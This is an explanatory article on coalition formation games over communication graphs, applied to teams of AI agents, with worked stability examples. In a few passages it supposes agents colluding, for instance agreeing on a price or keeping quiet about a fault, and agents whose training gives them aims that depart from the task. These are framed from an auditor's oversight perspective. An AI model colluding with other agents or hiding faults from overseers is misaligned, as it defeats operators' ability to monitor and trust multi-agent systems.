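# Coalitions of AI agents on networks: how to tell which groups are stable

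## Coalition games and networks of AI agents

A coalition formation game is a mathematical model of how individuals sort themselves into groups when each prefers some groups to others. Economists first used such models for people and firms, and engineers later applied them to wireless networks. The models can also describe AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal and can work with other such systems, though they may not fit them well.

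Suppose five agents are working on a large software project. One plans, two write code, one tests and one reviews security. The planner can message both coders, the second coder can also message the tester, and the tester can message the reviewer. No other messages get through. The operator credits agents for finished components, and a good team finishes more than its members would separately, but nobody assigns the teams. Someone relying on the result, perhaps the operator or a safety auditor, wants to know which teams will form and which will still exist once every agent has noticed its alternatives. That depends on what each agent gets from each possible team and which agents can message each other.

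### Coalitions and preferences

A *coalition* is a set of agents that work together. An agent alone is a coalition of one. A *partition* divides all the agents into coalitions so that each agent is in exactly one. For example, a partition could put the planner with the first coder, the second coder with the tester, and the reviewer alone. A partition can't include overlapping teams, which is a real restriction for software, since one program can easily serve two teams at once.

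In a *hedonic game* each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, a survey chapter, use a game with three agents as their running example. Every agent likes a pair best, being alone second and a group of three least. Agent 1 would rather pair with 2 than with 3, agent 2 with 3 than with 1, and agent 3 with 1 than with 2. In numbers, where only the order matters:

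- Agent 1: with agent 2, 2 points; with agent 3, 1 point; alone, 0; all three together, −1.
- Agents 2 and 3: the same scale, with agent 2's favourite partner being 3 and agent 3's being 1.

Three agents can be partitioned in five ways: all together, all alone, or in one of three pairs with the remaining agent left out. In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition, so if agent 1 is alone, it is indifferent to whether agents 2 and 3 pair up. This is a strong assumption. If agents 2 and 3 would use their partnership to win work away from agent 1, then agent 1 has a reason to care whether they pair up, and a hedonic game leaves that out.

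A preference here is only a ranking and implies nothing about feelings. Aziz and Savani allow the agents to be humans, robots or software. An AI agent's ranking might come from its instructions, the rewards that shaped it in training, or its owner's profit. If these conflict, the analyst has to decide which one drives the agent's choices, and this can't be determined from the mathematics.

### When the members can share what they earn

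A game has *transferable payoff* when a coalition earns a value, such as money, that its members can divide among themselves as they like. The model then starts from a characteristic function, $v$, which gives one number for each possible coalition. Airiau (2013) explains in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* that this number belongs to the coalition as a whole and that the members still have to share it out.

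A coalition's value often comes from pooling its members' resources. Meir's *Cooperative Game Theory Tutorial* gives an example in which three children have 6, 4 and 3 dollars, and a tub of ice cream costs 7 dollars for 500 grams, 9 for 750 or 11 for a kilogram. No child can buy a tub alone. The first child can get 750 grams with either of the others, the other two can get 500 grams together, and all three can get a kilogram. The same game could describe AI agents that pool their computing budgets to run jobs of different sizes.

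An outcome of such a game has two parts, a partition and a division of each coalition's value. Meir gives a small case with five players:

- Players 1, 2 and 3 together earn 9, and players 4 and 5 together earn 4.
- Payoffs of 3, 3, 3 and 3, 1 are a possible outcome; payoffs of 2, 3, 2 and 3, 3 are not.

In the second list, the first coalition's members receive 7 in total and the second's receive 6. This would require moving 2 units between the coalitions, but the rules allow sharing only within a coalition.

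It is hard to settle who joins a coalition separately from how its members divide the earnings. Airiau uses a game from earlier work in which A and B earn 90 as a pair, A and C earn 80, B and C earn 70, and all three together earn 120. If the three split the 120 equally, each gets 40, but A and B could leave and get 45 each. C could try to keep them by accepting less than 40. In a hedonic game, C could not do this, because an agent cannot make a coalition more attractive to others by giving something up.

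In the example, the game with transferable payoff becomes a hedonic game if the rule for dividing the payoff is fixed in advance, because each agent can then rank its coalitions by what it would receive. With equal shares, B gets 45 with A, 40 in the group of three and 35 with C. The choice between the models therefore depends on whether the agents can bargain over shares. The game is hedonic if the operator of the software project gives each agent its own fixed score, but it has transferable payoff if agents hold budgets on behalf of their owners and can pay each other.

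### Who can reach whom

So far, any set of agents could form a coalition. A *communication graph* limits which coalitions can form. Its nodes are the agents, and a link joins two agents that can deal with each other directly. A coalition is *feasible* if it is connected, meaning that a path of links passing only through members joins any two of its members.

Suppose three agents form a line, A–B–C, where A can message B and B can message C. A coalition is feasible if all its members can communicate, either directly or through other members. Each agent alone is feasible, as are A with B, B with C, and all three together, with B passing messages between A and C. A with C is not feasible, because the only route between them runs through B, which is outside the coalition. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) illustrates the rule with a network of gas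 pipelines, where two unconnected cities are unlikely to arrange a trade without intermediaries.

An agent can earn a share of a coalition's value just by connecting other agents. In an example from the lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, one player owns a left glove, another owns a right glove, and a third owns none. A pair sells for 1. If the two owners can deal directly, the third player adds nothing to any coalition. If they can reach each other only through the third player, a sale requires all three, and the Myerson value, a standard rule for dividing value on a network, gives each of them a third. An AI agent that relays messages between two specialists is in the same position as the third player.

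A link means that two agents can deal with each other, whether or not they want to. Igarashi and Elkind distinguish these links from preferences because other researchers use "hedonic game on a tree" for games in which the links mark who matters to whom. In the model with a communication graph, an agent may care a great deal about another it cannot message directly, and the two may still join the same coalition if a third agent connects them.

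### Adding up values

Ranking every coalition takes a lot of information. With ten agents, each agent belongs to 512 possible coalitions, and listing its preferences pair by pair takes 130,816 comparisons. *Additively separable preferences* cut this down. Each agent $i$ assigns a number $U(i,j)$ to every other agent $j$, positive or negative, and judges a coalition $X$ by the sum over its members:

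$$U_i(X) = \sum_{j \in X} U(i,j), \qquad U(i,i) = 0.$$

Describing ten agents' preferences then takes only 90 numbers. An agent alone scores zero, so it would rather be alone than in any coalition where the values it gives the other members add up to less than zero.

Igarashi and Elkind work through a parliament of three parties in a line, left–centre–right, where left and right cannot form a coalition without the centre. The left party values the centre at 1 and the right at −2. The centre values the left at 2 and the right at 0. The right values the centre at 2 and the left at 0. Adding up gives each party's score in each feasible coalition of more than one:

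| Coalition | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and centre | 1 | 2 | – |
| Centre and right | – | 0 | 2 |
| All three | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The left party would rather be alone than in the coalition of three, because its distaste for the right outweighs what it gains from the centre. The centre is indifferent to whether the right joins, and the right wants to join. The same numbers could apply to three AI agents in a chain, where the first loses more from the third's errors than it gains from the second's help.

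Two special cases matter for computation. Preferences are *symmetric* when any two agents value each other equally, so that $U(i,j) = U(j,i)$. They are *enemy-oriented* when each agent counts every other as either a friend, worth 1, or an enemy, worth minus the total number of agents. Among ten agents, an enemy is worth −10 and the other eight can add at most 8, so any coalition that includes an agent's enemy has negative total value for that agent.

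Adding up a separate value for each member cannot represent every ranking of groups, as a three-agent game from Aziz and Savani shows. Agent 1 prefers a pair with either of the others to being alone, so an additive rule must give both of them positive values and rank the group of three highest. But agent 1 ranks that group last, so no choice of values reproduces its preferences. AI agents are likely to run into the same problem. A second tester may add nothing once a team has one, and a coder may be useless without a planner, yet an additive agent gives each of them the same credit whoever else is in the group.

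### Where the models came from

In 1977, Roger Myerson studied games with transferable payoff in which a graph describes who can cooperate with whom. His paper, *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (reprinted in a collection as Myerson, 2003), proves that there is only one fair way to assign payoffs based on the graph, given its definition of fairness. *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980) then gave each person a utility that depends on the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. In a pure hedonic game, utility depends only on the coalition. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) helped make pure hedonic games a standard topic and introduced additively separable preferences. Research on cooperation graphs and research on hedonic games stayed largely separate for years. When Igarashi and Elkind put hedonic preferences on a communication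 graph in 2016, they still wrote that "very little is known" about the combination.

### What a network of AI agents looks like

The communication graph depends on how developers connect the AI agents. In a common design, an orchestrator agent splits a job into pieces and hands them to worker agents that report back only to it. The graph is a star with the orchestrator at the centre, so every feasible coalition of two or more agents includes the orchestrator. In another design, the agents are peers that read and write on a shared board. If every agent can address every other on the board, every pair has a link, every coalition is feasible, and the game is an ordinary hedonic game.

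Networks are less regular when the agents have different owners. A company may run a tightly linked cluster of its own agents and let only one of them deal with outside agents, such as the purchasing or sales agents of other firms. The links in such a network depend on contracts and access rights as much as on wiring, and payments between agents are natural because each agent has an owner with an account.

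Whether a coalition game is the right model depends on whether the agents' interests differ. Airiau treats separately the case where every agent wants the largest total value for the whole population. No agent then gains by breaking away, and how the value is shared no longer matters. The remaining problem is finding the best way to divide the agents into coalitions, which is still computationally hard. An orchestrator and workers that one company built for one purpose may come close to this case. They move away from it when each agent pursues its own score, or when training has given some of them aims that depart from the task. That is also when an auditor most needs to know which agents could band together.

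For the five agents on the software project, the analyst first draws the network and works out which teams it allows. The analyst then decides which kinds of departure a partition must withstand to count as stable, and checks whether the shape of the network guarantees that a stable partition exists. If one exists, the analyst computes it and, if the agents can pay each other, finds out whether payments could hold together a team that would otherwise split. Real agents may regroup without anyone computing a partition for them, so it also matters whether their separate moves lead to a stable one. Finally, the analyst compares the prediction with the teams the agents actually form.

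## Deciding which groups the network allows

A link joins two agents that can deal with each other directly. This could mean that they share a message channel, that each has permission to act on the other's requests, that both can write to the same file, or that their owners have a contract. The analyst has to choose one meaning before drawing the graph, because each gives a different graph and allows different groups.

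### What counts as a link

On the software project, the message channels connect the five agents in a line: first coder, planner, second coder, tester, reviewer. There are 15 feasible coalitions, each an unbroken stretch of that line.

The developer's setup determines which channels exist between agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for the company's coding agent, compares two arrangements. Subagents are helpers that return a result to the agent that called them, so the network is a star. In an agent team, an experimental feature, any member can message any other by name, so every pair is linked. Subagents can also message each other if the main agent gave them names, so a network drawn as a star may have extra links between subagents.

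A channel does not give an agent permission to do what a message asks. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for messages between agents from different developers, covers when an agent asks for authorization but not what that authorization allows. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, what it allows depends on the agent's own implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension of the protocol. Suppose the tester can message the reviewer, but the reviewer may not take work from the tester. If links stand for permissions, the line loses its last link, the one between the tester and the reviewer. The other four agents can form 10 feasible coalitions among themselves, and the reviewer can only be alone, which makes 11 in total.

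A shared board has the opposite effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical board as a dictionary, database or structured document that all agents can read and write. If all five agents can read and write the project's files, all 31 possible coalitions are feasible.

Some boards have gatekeepers, though. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents a system whose agents communicate only through a board. In each round a control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and chooses which agents act next. A cleaner agent removes messages it judges useless. If these two only manage the discussion, the network should link every pair of agents. If either has interests of its own, the other agents need its cooperation to keep communicating, and it is closer to the hub of a star network.

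Contracts can move links as well as add or remove them. Suppose the reviewer belongs to an outside security firm whose contract lets it deal only with the planner. A planner–reviewer link then replaces the tester–reviewer link, and the number of allowed coalitions becomes 17. Twelve of these include the planner (2 × 2 × 3), since the first coder can be in or out, the reviewer can be in or out, and the coalition can include the second coder, both the second coder and the tester, or neither. The other five are each of the remaining four agents alone, and the second coder with the tester.

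Which connections should count depends on what the group would have to do. Agents that need to change shared code need permissions, and agents that need to divide earnings probably need a contract between their owners. An auditor looking for collusion, where some agents coordinate towards an outcome that departs from their task, should count every channel, since agents can collude without a contract.

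### Counting the feasible coalitions

The shape of the network matters more as the number of agents grows. For ten agents, the counts for four simple shapes are:

- Line: a coalition is an unbroken stretch, and its two end agents determine it. There are 45 pairs of different ends and 10 stretches of one agent, so 55 in all, or $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ agents.
- Ring: a stretch of any length from 1 to 9 can start at any of the ten agents, which gives 90. The whole ring adds one, for 91, or $n(n-1)+1$.
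- Star: the hub can join with any subset of the nine workers, including none, which gives $2^9 = 512$. Without the hub, a worker can only be alone, which adds 9, for 521, or $2^{n-1}+n-1$.
- All linked: each agent is either in or out, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Leaving out the empty set makes 1,023, or $2^n-1$.

A formula in *Enumerating the total number of subtrees of trees* (2012) confirms the count for the star: it gives 520 connected groups that include at least one worker, and the hub alone makes 521. *Graphs and unicyclic graphs with extremal number of connected induced subgraphs* (Dossou-Olory, 2018) shows that, among connected networks, the line has the fewest feasible coalitions and the fully linked network has the most. For ten agents, these limits are 55 and 1,023. Among networks without cycles, the star has the most.

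A mistake about one link can be harmless or serious, depending on the network's shape. In the fully linked network, removing a link rules out only the pair it joined, because in any larger coalition a third member connects the two. Removing the middle link of the line rules out 25 of the 55 coalitions, since it leaves two lines of five with 15 coalitions each. Cutting one worker off from the star rules out 256 of 521.

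A line and a star of ten agents allow the same number of partitions, although the star allows more coalitions. Both networks have nine links and no cycles, so each choice of links to cut gives a different partition, for a total of $2^9 = 512$. The ring allows 1,014 partitions and the fully linked network 115,975. Each partition is a possible answer, and the analyst may have to check it against every coalition that might break it up. A star has more than nine times as many of these coalitions as a line.

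### What a star means for an orchestrator

In a star, every coalition of two or more agents includes the hub, and the hub can be in only one coalition. Every partition therefore consists of the hub's coalition, which may be the hub alone, and any remaining workers, each on their own.

A worker under an orchestrator can thus work with the orchestrator or alone. Two workers cannot form a group on their own, even if they would do well as a pair. For example, when a user of Claude Code wants subagents to work in sequence, the main agent passes the relevant results from one to the next, according to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor, because workers can collude without the orchestrator only if they have a channel that is missing from the graph.

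The property can also mislead. An orchestrator that runs two separate jobs, each with its own workers, counts as the centre of one large coalition, and the model cannot represent competition between the jobs. A different problem arises if the analyst draws a shared board as a node, because the graph becomes a star centred on the board, wrongly suggesting that the agents can form only one group at a time. The correct drawing links the agents directly, since the board is not an agent.

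Several groups of more than one agent can exist at once when workers have workers of their own. Claude Code's subagents can start further subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Suppose ten agents consist of an orchestrator, three leads under it and two workers under each lead. Each lead can form a group with its own workers, which gives three groups of three and leaves the orchestrator on its own. But this network has 143 feasible coalitions, far fewer than the star. Of these, $5^3 = 125$ include the orchestrator, because each of the three branches can either stay out or join in four ways (the lead with any subset of its workers). Another 12 have a lead but not the orchestrator, and the last 6 are single workers.

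### When one member must reach everyone

Under the connectedness rule, ten agents linked in a line can form one coalition, even though a message between the two ends has to pass through the other eight. *On a Simple Hedonic Game with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Bilò, Gourvès and Monnot, 2025) studies a stricter rule, under which a coalition is feasible only if one member has a direct link to every other member. That member can coordinate the group without a relay. In this game, every agent wants to be in the largest feasible group, which can leave many agents alone.

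In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Bilò and colleagues argue that communication over many steps may be slower, more costly, and prone to errors. One of their examples is a group of buyers who pool their orders for a discount. One buyer negotiates with the seller and hands out the goods, so all the others have to trust that buyer.

The stricter rule makes a large difference in long, thin networks and none in a star:

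| Ten agents | Connected coalitions | Coalitions with a direct coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 55 | 27 |
| Ring | 91 | 30 |
| Orchestrator, leads and workers | 143 | 35 |
| Star | 521 | 521 |
| All linked | 1,023 | 1,023 |

In the line, for instance, no agent has more than two neighbours, so only the 10 single agents, 9 pairs and 8 groups of three remain. On the software project, the rule excludes the whole team of five and both groups of four, which leaves 12 of the 15 coalitions. A group with a direct coordinator stays feasible if any other member leaves, but under the connectedness rule, a group in a line splits if it loses a member from the middle.

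The stricter rule is worth taking seriously for language-model agents. A Claude Code subagent returns only a summary of its work, so an agent further along may get a summary of a summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that in a network of peers, a failure may pass through several delegations before it surfaces. A group that has to build something together probably needs a coordinator, or at least short routes. But agents that only have to agree on a price or keep quiet about a fault need to pass on very little, so an auditor who doesn't want to miss such a group should use connectedness.

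### Who can talk and who cares

In some graphs in this field, links show how much agents value each other, though the graphs look just like communication graphs. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein, 2014) uses graphs this way. Each agent judges a coalition by the average value it assigns to the members, including a value of zero for itself.

In one example, six agents form two triangles, and each agent also has one link to an agent in the other triangle. Agents value each other at 1 if they are linked and at 0 otherwise. If all six work together, each agent values three of the six members, an average of 1/2. In its own triangle it values two of the three, an average of 2/3, so every agent prefers its triangle. If the agents added the values instead of averaging them, as in the additively separable games of the previous section, they would prefer the group of six, which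 would give each of them 3 rather than 2.

If the same drawing is a communication graph, it does not show what the agents prefer. Two agents from different triangles with no link between them can form a pair if the links show preferences, but neither gains from it. If the links show communication channels, the two cannot form a pair, even if both would gain a lot. An analyst unsure which kind of graph a paper uses can check what a missing link means there. In *Testing Stability Properties in Graphical Hedonic Games* (2018), for instance, links mark friends and enemies, and an agent is indifferent to anyone it has no link with.

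A system's graph of channels can differ a great deal from its graph of preferences. A planner may have a channel to a coder but prefer not to work with it because the coder's errors reduce the planner's credit. Message logs are good evidence of channels but weak evidence of preferences, since agents may exchange many messages only because their instructions require it.

Confusing the graph of channels with the graph of preferences can lead an analyst to apply the wrong theorem. Aziz and colleagues prove that a partition that is stable in one common sense exists when links mark the pairs of agents who value each other at 1, all other values are 0, and the graph has no cycles. An orchestrator's star of channels also has no cycles, but the theorem doesn't apply to it unless the agents' preferences follow the same links.

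### Errors in drawing the network

The definition of a feasible coalition assumes that links work in both directions, but software links often don't. In the A2A specification, a client starts requests and a remote agent answers them, so over that connection the remote agent can accept an offer to form a group but cannot make one. Claude Code has separate controls for sending and receiving messages between sessions, which are running copies of the agent. Anthropic notes that a message to a session on another machine can arrive without a reply address, in which case the receiver cannot answer. One-way links show up in the logs as requests that never get a reply. The analyst should keep a link only if both agents can send what forming a group requires, which may be as little as an offer and an answer.

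A relay outside the group is easy to miss because messages still get through. The planner can reach the tester only through the second coder, which could delay, change or stop what it passes on. An analyst can spot such a relay because it handles every exchange between the two, and their contact ends when it goes offline. The analyst should then add the relay to the coalition or rule the coalition out. This applies only to relays that can choose what to pass on, so a mail server that forwards everything unchanged counts as part of the link.

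Links can also change during the task. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) predicts from agents' plans whether a group is likely to fail at its task, and if so opens a temporary channel in which its members can revise the plans. Members can contact agents outside the channel, who then join it. Permissions can also lapse. Under A2A's rules, a credential that an agent obtains partway through a task does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. A software update can add links, as when a release in Anthropic (2026)'s notes for the first week of August let Claude Code sessions message each other. When a user turns on agent teams, a subagent that the main agent names starts as a teammate, so a star can gain links between workers without anyone asking for a team.

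An agent in the logs that isn't in the original graph, or a working group that the graph rules out, suggests that the network has changed. If the analyst knows in advance which links may come and go, it helps to draw two graphs, one with only the permanent links and one that also includes every link that might open. Adding a link never makes a feasible coalition infeasible, so any coalition that is feasible in the first graph remains feasible throughout. If a coalition is infeasible even in the second graph, it can never form unless the agents find a route that isn't in the graph.

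## Choosing a test of stability

Whether a partition is stable depends on which departures it has to withstand. In one system an agent can join any team it can reach, in another it needs the team's consent, and in a third several agents can leave together and form a new team. Each rule gives a different test, and a partition can pass one and fail another.

The three-party parliament of Igarashi and Elkind is small enough to run every test by hand. Replace the left, centre and right parties with AI agents A, B and C in a line, A–B–C, and keep the values: A values B at 1 and C at −2, B values A at 2 and C at 0, and C values B at 2 and A at 0. The line allows four partitions, which give the agents these scores:

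| Partition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A partition is *individually rational* if no agent is worse off in it than working alone. Only the team of three fails this minimum requirement, because A gets −1. If agents are always free to leave and work alone, a partition that isn't individually rational also fails all five tests below.

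### Five tests

Let $\pi$ be a partition, $\pi(i)$ the coalition in $\pi$ that contains agent $i$, and $U_i(X)$ agent $i$'s score for coalition $X$. The definitions depend only on the order of the scores, so they work for any ranking, whether or not it comes from adding up values.

Two tests are about groups of agents that leave together:

- A partition is *core stable* if there is no feasible coalition $X$ with $U_i(X) > U_i(\pi(i))$ for every member $i$. In words, no connected group exists whose members would all be strictly better off in it than where they are.
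- It is *strictly core stable* if there is no feasible coalition $X$ with $U_i(X) \ge U_i(\pi(i))$ for every member and a strict gain for at least one. Here a group can break up the partition even if some of its members gain nothing.

The other three are about a single agent $i$ that moves to another coalition $X$ in the partition, or leaves to be alone, in which case $X$ is empty. The move is feasible if $X \cup \{i\}$ is connected.

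- A partition is *Nash stable* if no feasible move has $U_i(X \cup \{i\}) > U_i(\pi(i))$. The agent moves whenever it gains, welcome or not.
- It is *individually stable* if no agent has such a move that also satisfies $U_j(X \cup \{i\}) \ge U_j(X)$ for every $j$ in $X$. Any member who would lose can veto the newcomer.
- It is *in-neighbour stable* if no agent has such a move that satisfies the same condition for every $j$ in $X$ with a direct link to $i$. Only the newcomer's own contacts have a veto.

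In the example, the partition {A, B}, {C} is core stable. No group can form in which every member gains, because A and B already have the highest scores they can get in any feasible coalition and C can't do better alone. The partition is also strictly core stable. C can gain only in a coalition with B, but B would lose 2 points in {B, C} and A would lose 2 points in the team of three.

It is also individually stable. C would gain 2 points by joining A and B, but A would refuse because it would fall from 1 to −1. Neither A nor B wants to move.

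Under Nash stability A has no veto, so C joins A and B and the partition fails. The other three partitions also fail. If all three agents are together, A leaves. If A is alone and B and C are paired, or if all three are alone, B moves to A. So no partition is Nash stable. The agents could cycle, with C joining A and B, A leaving, and B then leaving C for A, which restores the original partition.

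In-neighbour stability also fails. C has a link to B but not to A, so C needs only B's consent to join them. B scores 2 with or without C, and the definition counts indifference as consent, so C can join. The other partitions fail as before, since A accepts B and nobody needs consent to be alone.

This last result depends on a tie. If B valued C at −0.1 instead of 0, B would refuse C, and {A, B}, {C} would be in-neighbour stable. Ties are probably common among software agents, for instance when an agent's score depends only on its own component, so the analyst should find out how an agent responds to a request that makes no difference to it. Igarashi and Elkind also define a milder version, in which a contact can admit a newcomer only if every member of the enlarged team is still at least as well off as alone. Admitting C would leave A at −1, so C cannot join, and {A, B}, {C} is stable under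 this version.

### Which tests imply which

Every Nash stable partition is in-neighbour stable, and every in-neighbour stable partition is individually stable, because each added veto removes some of the moves a partition must withstand. How much the vetoes differ depends on the network. If every pair of agents is linked, all members of a team are the newcomer's contacts, so in-neighbour stability is the same as individual stability. In a star, a worker needs only the hub's consent, however many other workers are on the team.

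Strict core stability implies core stability. It also implies individual stability, because the strict core rules out any new team in which at least one member gains and none loses, and an agent who gains by joining a team without harming its members would form such a team.

Core stability and individual stability don't imply each other, as two changes to the example show. In the first, A values C at 0 instead of −2. The partition {A, B}, {C} is still core stable, because A and B can't do any better. But it is no longer individually stable, because C can now join them without anyone objecting.

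In the second, A and C value each other at 2 and B at −1, while B values each of them at 1. A and C can reach each other only through B. If everyone is alone, the partition is individually stable, because neither A nor C accepts B as its only partner, so no single move succeeds. It isn't core stable, because all three would gain by forming a team at once, with A and C getting 1 point each and B getting 2.

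Core stability and Nash stability don't imply each other either. In the original example, the partition {A, B}, {C} is even strictly core stable, but it isn't Nash stable. To see the reverse, suppose a job gives each agent 1 point if all three work on it, but if only two try it, each of them loses 1 point. The partition with every agent alone is then Nash stable but not core stable. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) shows that neither implies the other even if agents care only about the size of their group.

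A partition that is both core stable and Nash stable can still fall apart if two agents swap places. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, give an example with four agents, which also works on a ring 1–2–3–4–1. Each agent wants to be in a pair with one of its two neighbours:

- Agent 1 prefers 2 to 4, and agent 2 prefers 3 to 1.
- Agent 3 prefers 4 to 2, and agent 4 prefers 1 to 3.

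When agents 1 and 2 form one pair and agents 3 and 4 form the other, 1 and 3 have their favourite partners, but 2 and 4 would each gain by trading places. Neither can make the trade alone, because a single move would create a group of three, which every agent ranks below being alone. If 2 and 4 do trade places, 1 and 3 then want to trade back.

*Strong Nash stability* covers such cases. *Hedonic coalition formation games* (Karakaya, 2011) defines it as the absence of any joint move that would benefit everyone taking part, including swaps and moves in which a group joins an existing coalition together. On the ring, agents 2 and 4 have no direct link, so they would have to arrange the swap through 1 or 3, who both lose from it. The usual definitions on a network only check whether the new coalitions are connected, so the analyst has to check separately whether the agents coordinating a move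 can talk to each other.

### Matching the test to the rules for joining and leaving

Karakaya distinguishes who can move from what movers are entitled to do. A citizen of one EU country can move to another without asking either country, which corresponds to Nash stability. A club member can leave freely but needs the approval of another club's members to join it, which corresponds to individual stability. In a system of AI agents, permissions and protocols usually determine these entitlements, so the analyst can often choose the right test by checking the configuration.

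Nash stability fits open joining, such as a shared board on which any agent can add itself to a task. It is also a cautious choice when the analyst doesn't know the admission rule, because a Nash stable partition withstands single moves under all three rules. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses it as the main test because it gives a strong guarantee against single moves and, under the paper's assumptions, is quick to check. However, there may be no partition that passes, as in the example. If teams can refuse newcomers, the test can also reject a partition because of moves that a team would block.

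Individual stability fits teams in which any member can block a newcomer who would harm it, for instance because each agent has a different owner who must approve sharing its data. But Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, point out that unanimous consent, which the EU and NATO use to admit members, may be impractical or undesirable for smaller groups. They also study majority votes, where a newcomer gets in if at least as many members gain as lose. Under this rule, C cannot join A and B, because A would lose and B is indifferent. If B gained anything, the vote would be tied and C would get in.

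In-neighbour stability fits systems in which a contact admits new members, such as an orchestrator that recruits workers or a gateway agent that deals with other firms on behalf of its company's agents. Igarashi and Elkind compare it to an academic job application, which is unlikely to succeed if the applicant's prospective mentors reject it. An agent can't easily ask for consent from members it can't message, so this rule is often the realistic choice in a sparse network. Its weakness is that a contact can admit an agent at other members' expense, as B does at A's.

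Core stability suits cases where several agents can agree among themselves to leave together. This makes it the natural test for an auditor worried about collusion, since colluding agents need only each other's agreement and are unlikely to ask anyone else. The auditor should also test single moves, because in a core stable partition one agent may still move to a team whose members are merely indifferent to its arrival.

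The strict core covers both kinds of departure if joining requires consent. Karakaya proves that when agents can leave freely but need approval to join, the strictly core stable partitions are exactly those that withstand joint moves of any size in which at least one mover gains and none loses. This test is useful if some agents agree to any request that doesn't hurt them, but it can be too demanding. In a variant by Igarashi and Elkind, B likes A and C equally, and A and C are enemies. Pairing B with A is core stable and Nash stable, but it isn't strictly core stable, because C would gain by pairing with B instead, and B would be no worse off. Pairing B with C fails for the same reason, so the strict core is empty.

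Some systems also restrict leaving. An agent may hold a lock on shared files, or its contract may bind it until the job is done. *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) defines *contractual Nash stability* for agents that can join any group but need their current group's permission to leave. It compares this to criminal gangs, which are easier to join than to leave. In the A–B–C example, this rule reverses the result. A can't leave the team of three because B would lose 2 points, and B can't leave C because C would lose 2. But when C is alone, it needs nobody's permission to join A and B.

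| Rule | Test | Stable partitions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can join | Nash | None |
| The newcomer's contacts must agree | In-neighbour | None |
| No more members lose than gain | Majority vote | {A, B}, {C} |
| Every member must agree | Individual | {A, B}, {C} |
| A subgroup can leave together | Core | {A, B}, {C} |
| Anyone can join, but the old group must agree to the exit | Contractual Nash | {A, B, C} and {A}, {B, C} |
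| Both the old and the new group must agree | Contractual individual | All except everyone alone |

The agents' preferences are the same in every row, so an analyst who gets the rules wrong can predict the wrong teams even while knowing exactly what each agent wants.

On a network, an agent's exit can also split its old team in two, as when B leaves the team of three. Igarashi and Elkind's definition restricts only the coalition that the agent joins, so B may leave, and A and C must then count as separate coalitions. An operator might instead forbid an agent to leave if its exit would split the team. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for teams with a minimum size, where an exit can leave the old team too small.

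The difference can matter a great deal to the agent in the middle. Take the case where A and C put up with B only to reach each other, and suppose B dislikes them too, at −1 each. In the team of three, A and C score 1 each and B scores −2, so B leaves if it can. If B has to keep the team connected, the team is Nash stable even though B would rather be alone.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests accounts for the burden of moving. Bullinger and colleagues mention students who create administrative work each time they switch project groups. An AI agent that changes teams may need new credentials and has to read the new team's files and instructions. Suppose an agent in the example loses 1 point each time it moves, and agents can join and leave freely. A would gain only 1 point by leaving the team of three, and the lost point cancels that gain. A therefore stays, and that team becomes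 the only Nash stable partition. If an agent loses 2 points per move, every partition is Nash stable, including the one with everyone alone. A measured preference for another team is therefore weak evidence that an agent would move. In the study by Guo and colleagues, a "deviation" is only an agent's statement that it would prefer a different group, and the agent loses nothing by making it.

The tests also assume that agents are *myopic*, meaning they compare their scores before and after a move and ignore what others might do next. Foresight can undo the effect of a moving cost. With a moving cost of 1 point, A stays in the team of three if it looks only one step ahead. But if A foresees that B will then leave C to join it, A expects to end up at 1 instead of −1. This gain of 2 points exceeds the moving cost, so A leaves. Foresight can also discourage a move. If C joins A and B, the circle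 of moves that follows ends with C alone again, so whether joining is worthwhile depends on how long C can work with B before that happens.

Economists have developed tests for agents that look ahead. *Dynamically Stable Matching* (2019) describes research in which agents understand the final consequences of their moves. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (2021) defines a farsightedly stable set of arrangements. A group that could profit by moving out of the set is deterred because a later move by others might harm one of its members. Such a set can contain several arrangements, so it may give a less definite prediction than the simpler tests. The analyst must also know how far ahead the agents look, which is hard to establish for a language model whose planning may vary with its prompt.

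Stability can also depend on past moves. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who wants to be alone, and Bob, who wants to be with Alice. If agents can join any group freely, neither partition is stable, because Bob joins Alice when they are apart and Alice leaves when they are together. This cycle can end if experience changes their preferences, for example if Bob values Alice less each time she leaves. AI agents that keep records of earlier collaborations could behave similarly, and then a test based on their initial preferences would miss the partition they settle on.

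Finally, the tests give little or no weight to agents outside the group that moves. When B leaves C for A, C loses 2 points, but this counts only if B needs permission to leave. Hedonic preferences also leave out any effect that one coalition has on another, as Aziz and Savani note. Where such effects exist, a group considering leaving has to guess how the remaining agents will regroup, and different guesses lead to different versions of the core. In one version, which *Dynamically Stable Matching* attributes to Ray and Vohra, the departing group expects the others to reach a binding agreement among themselves.

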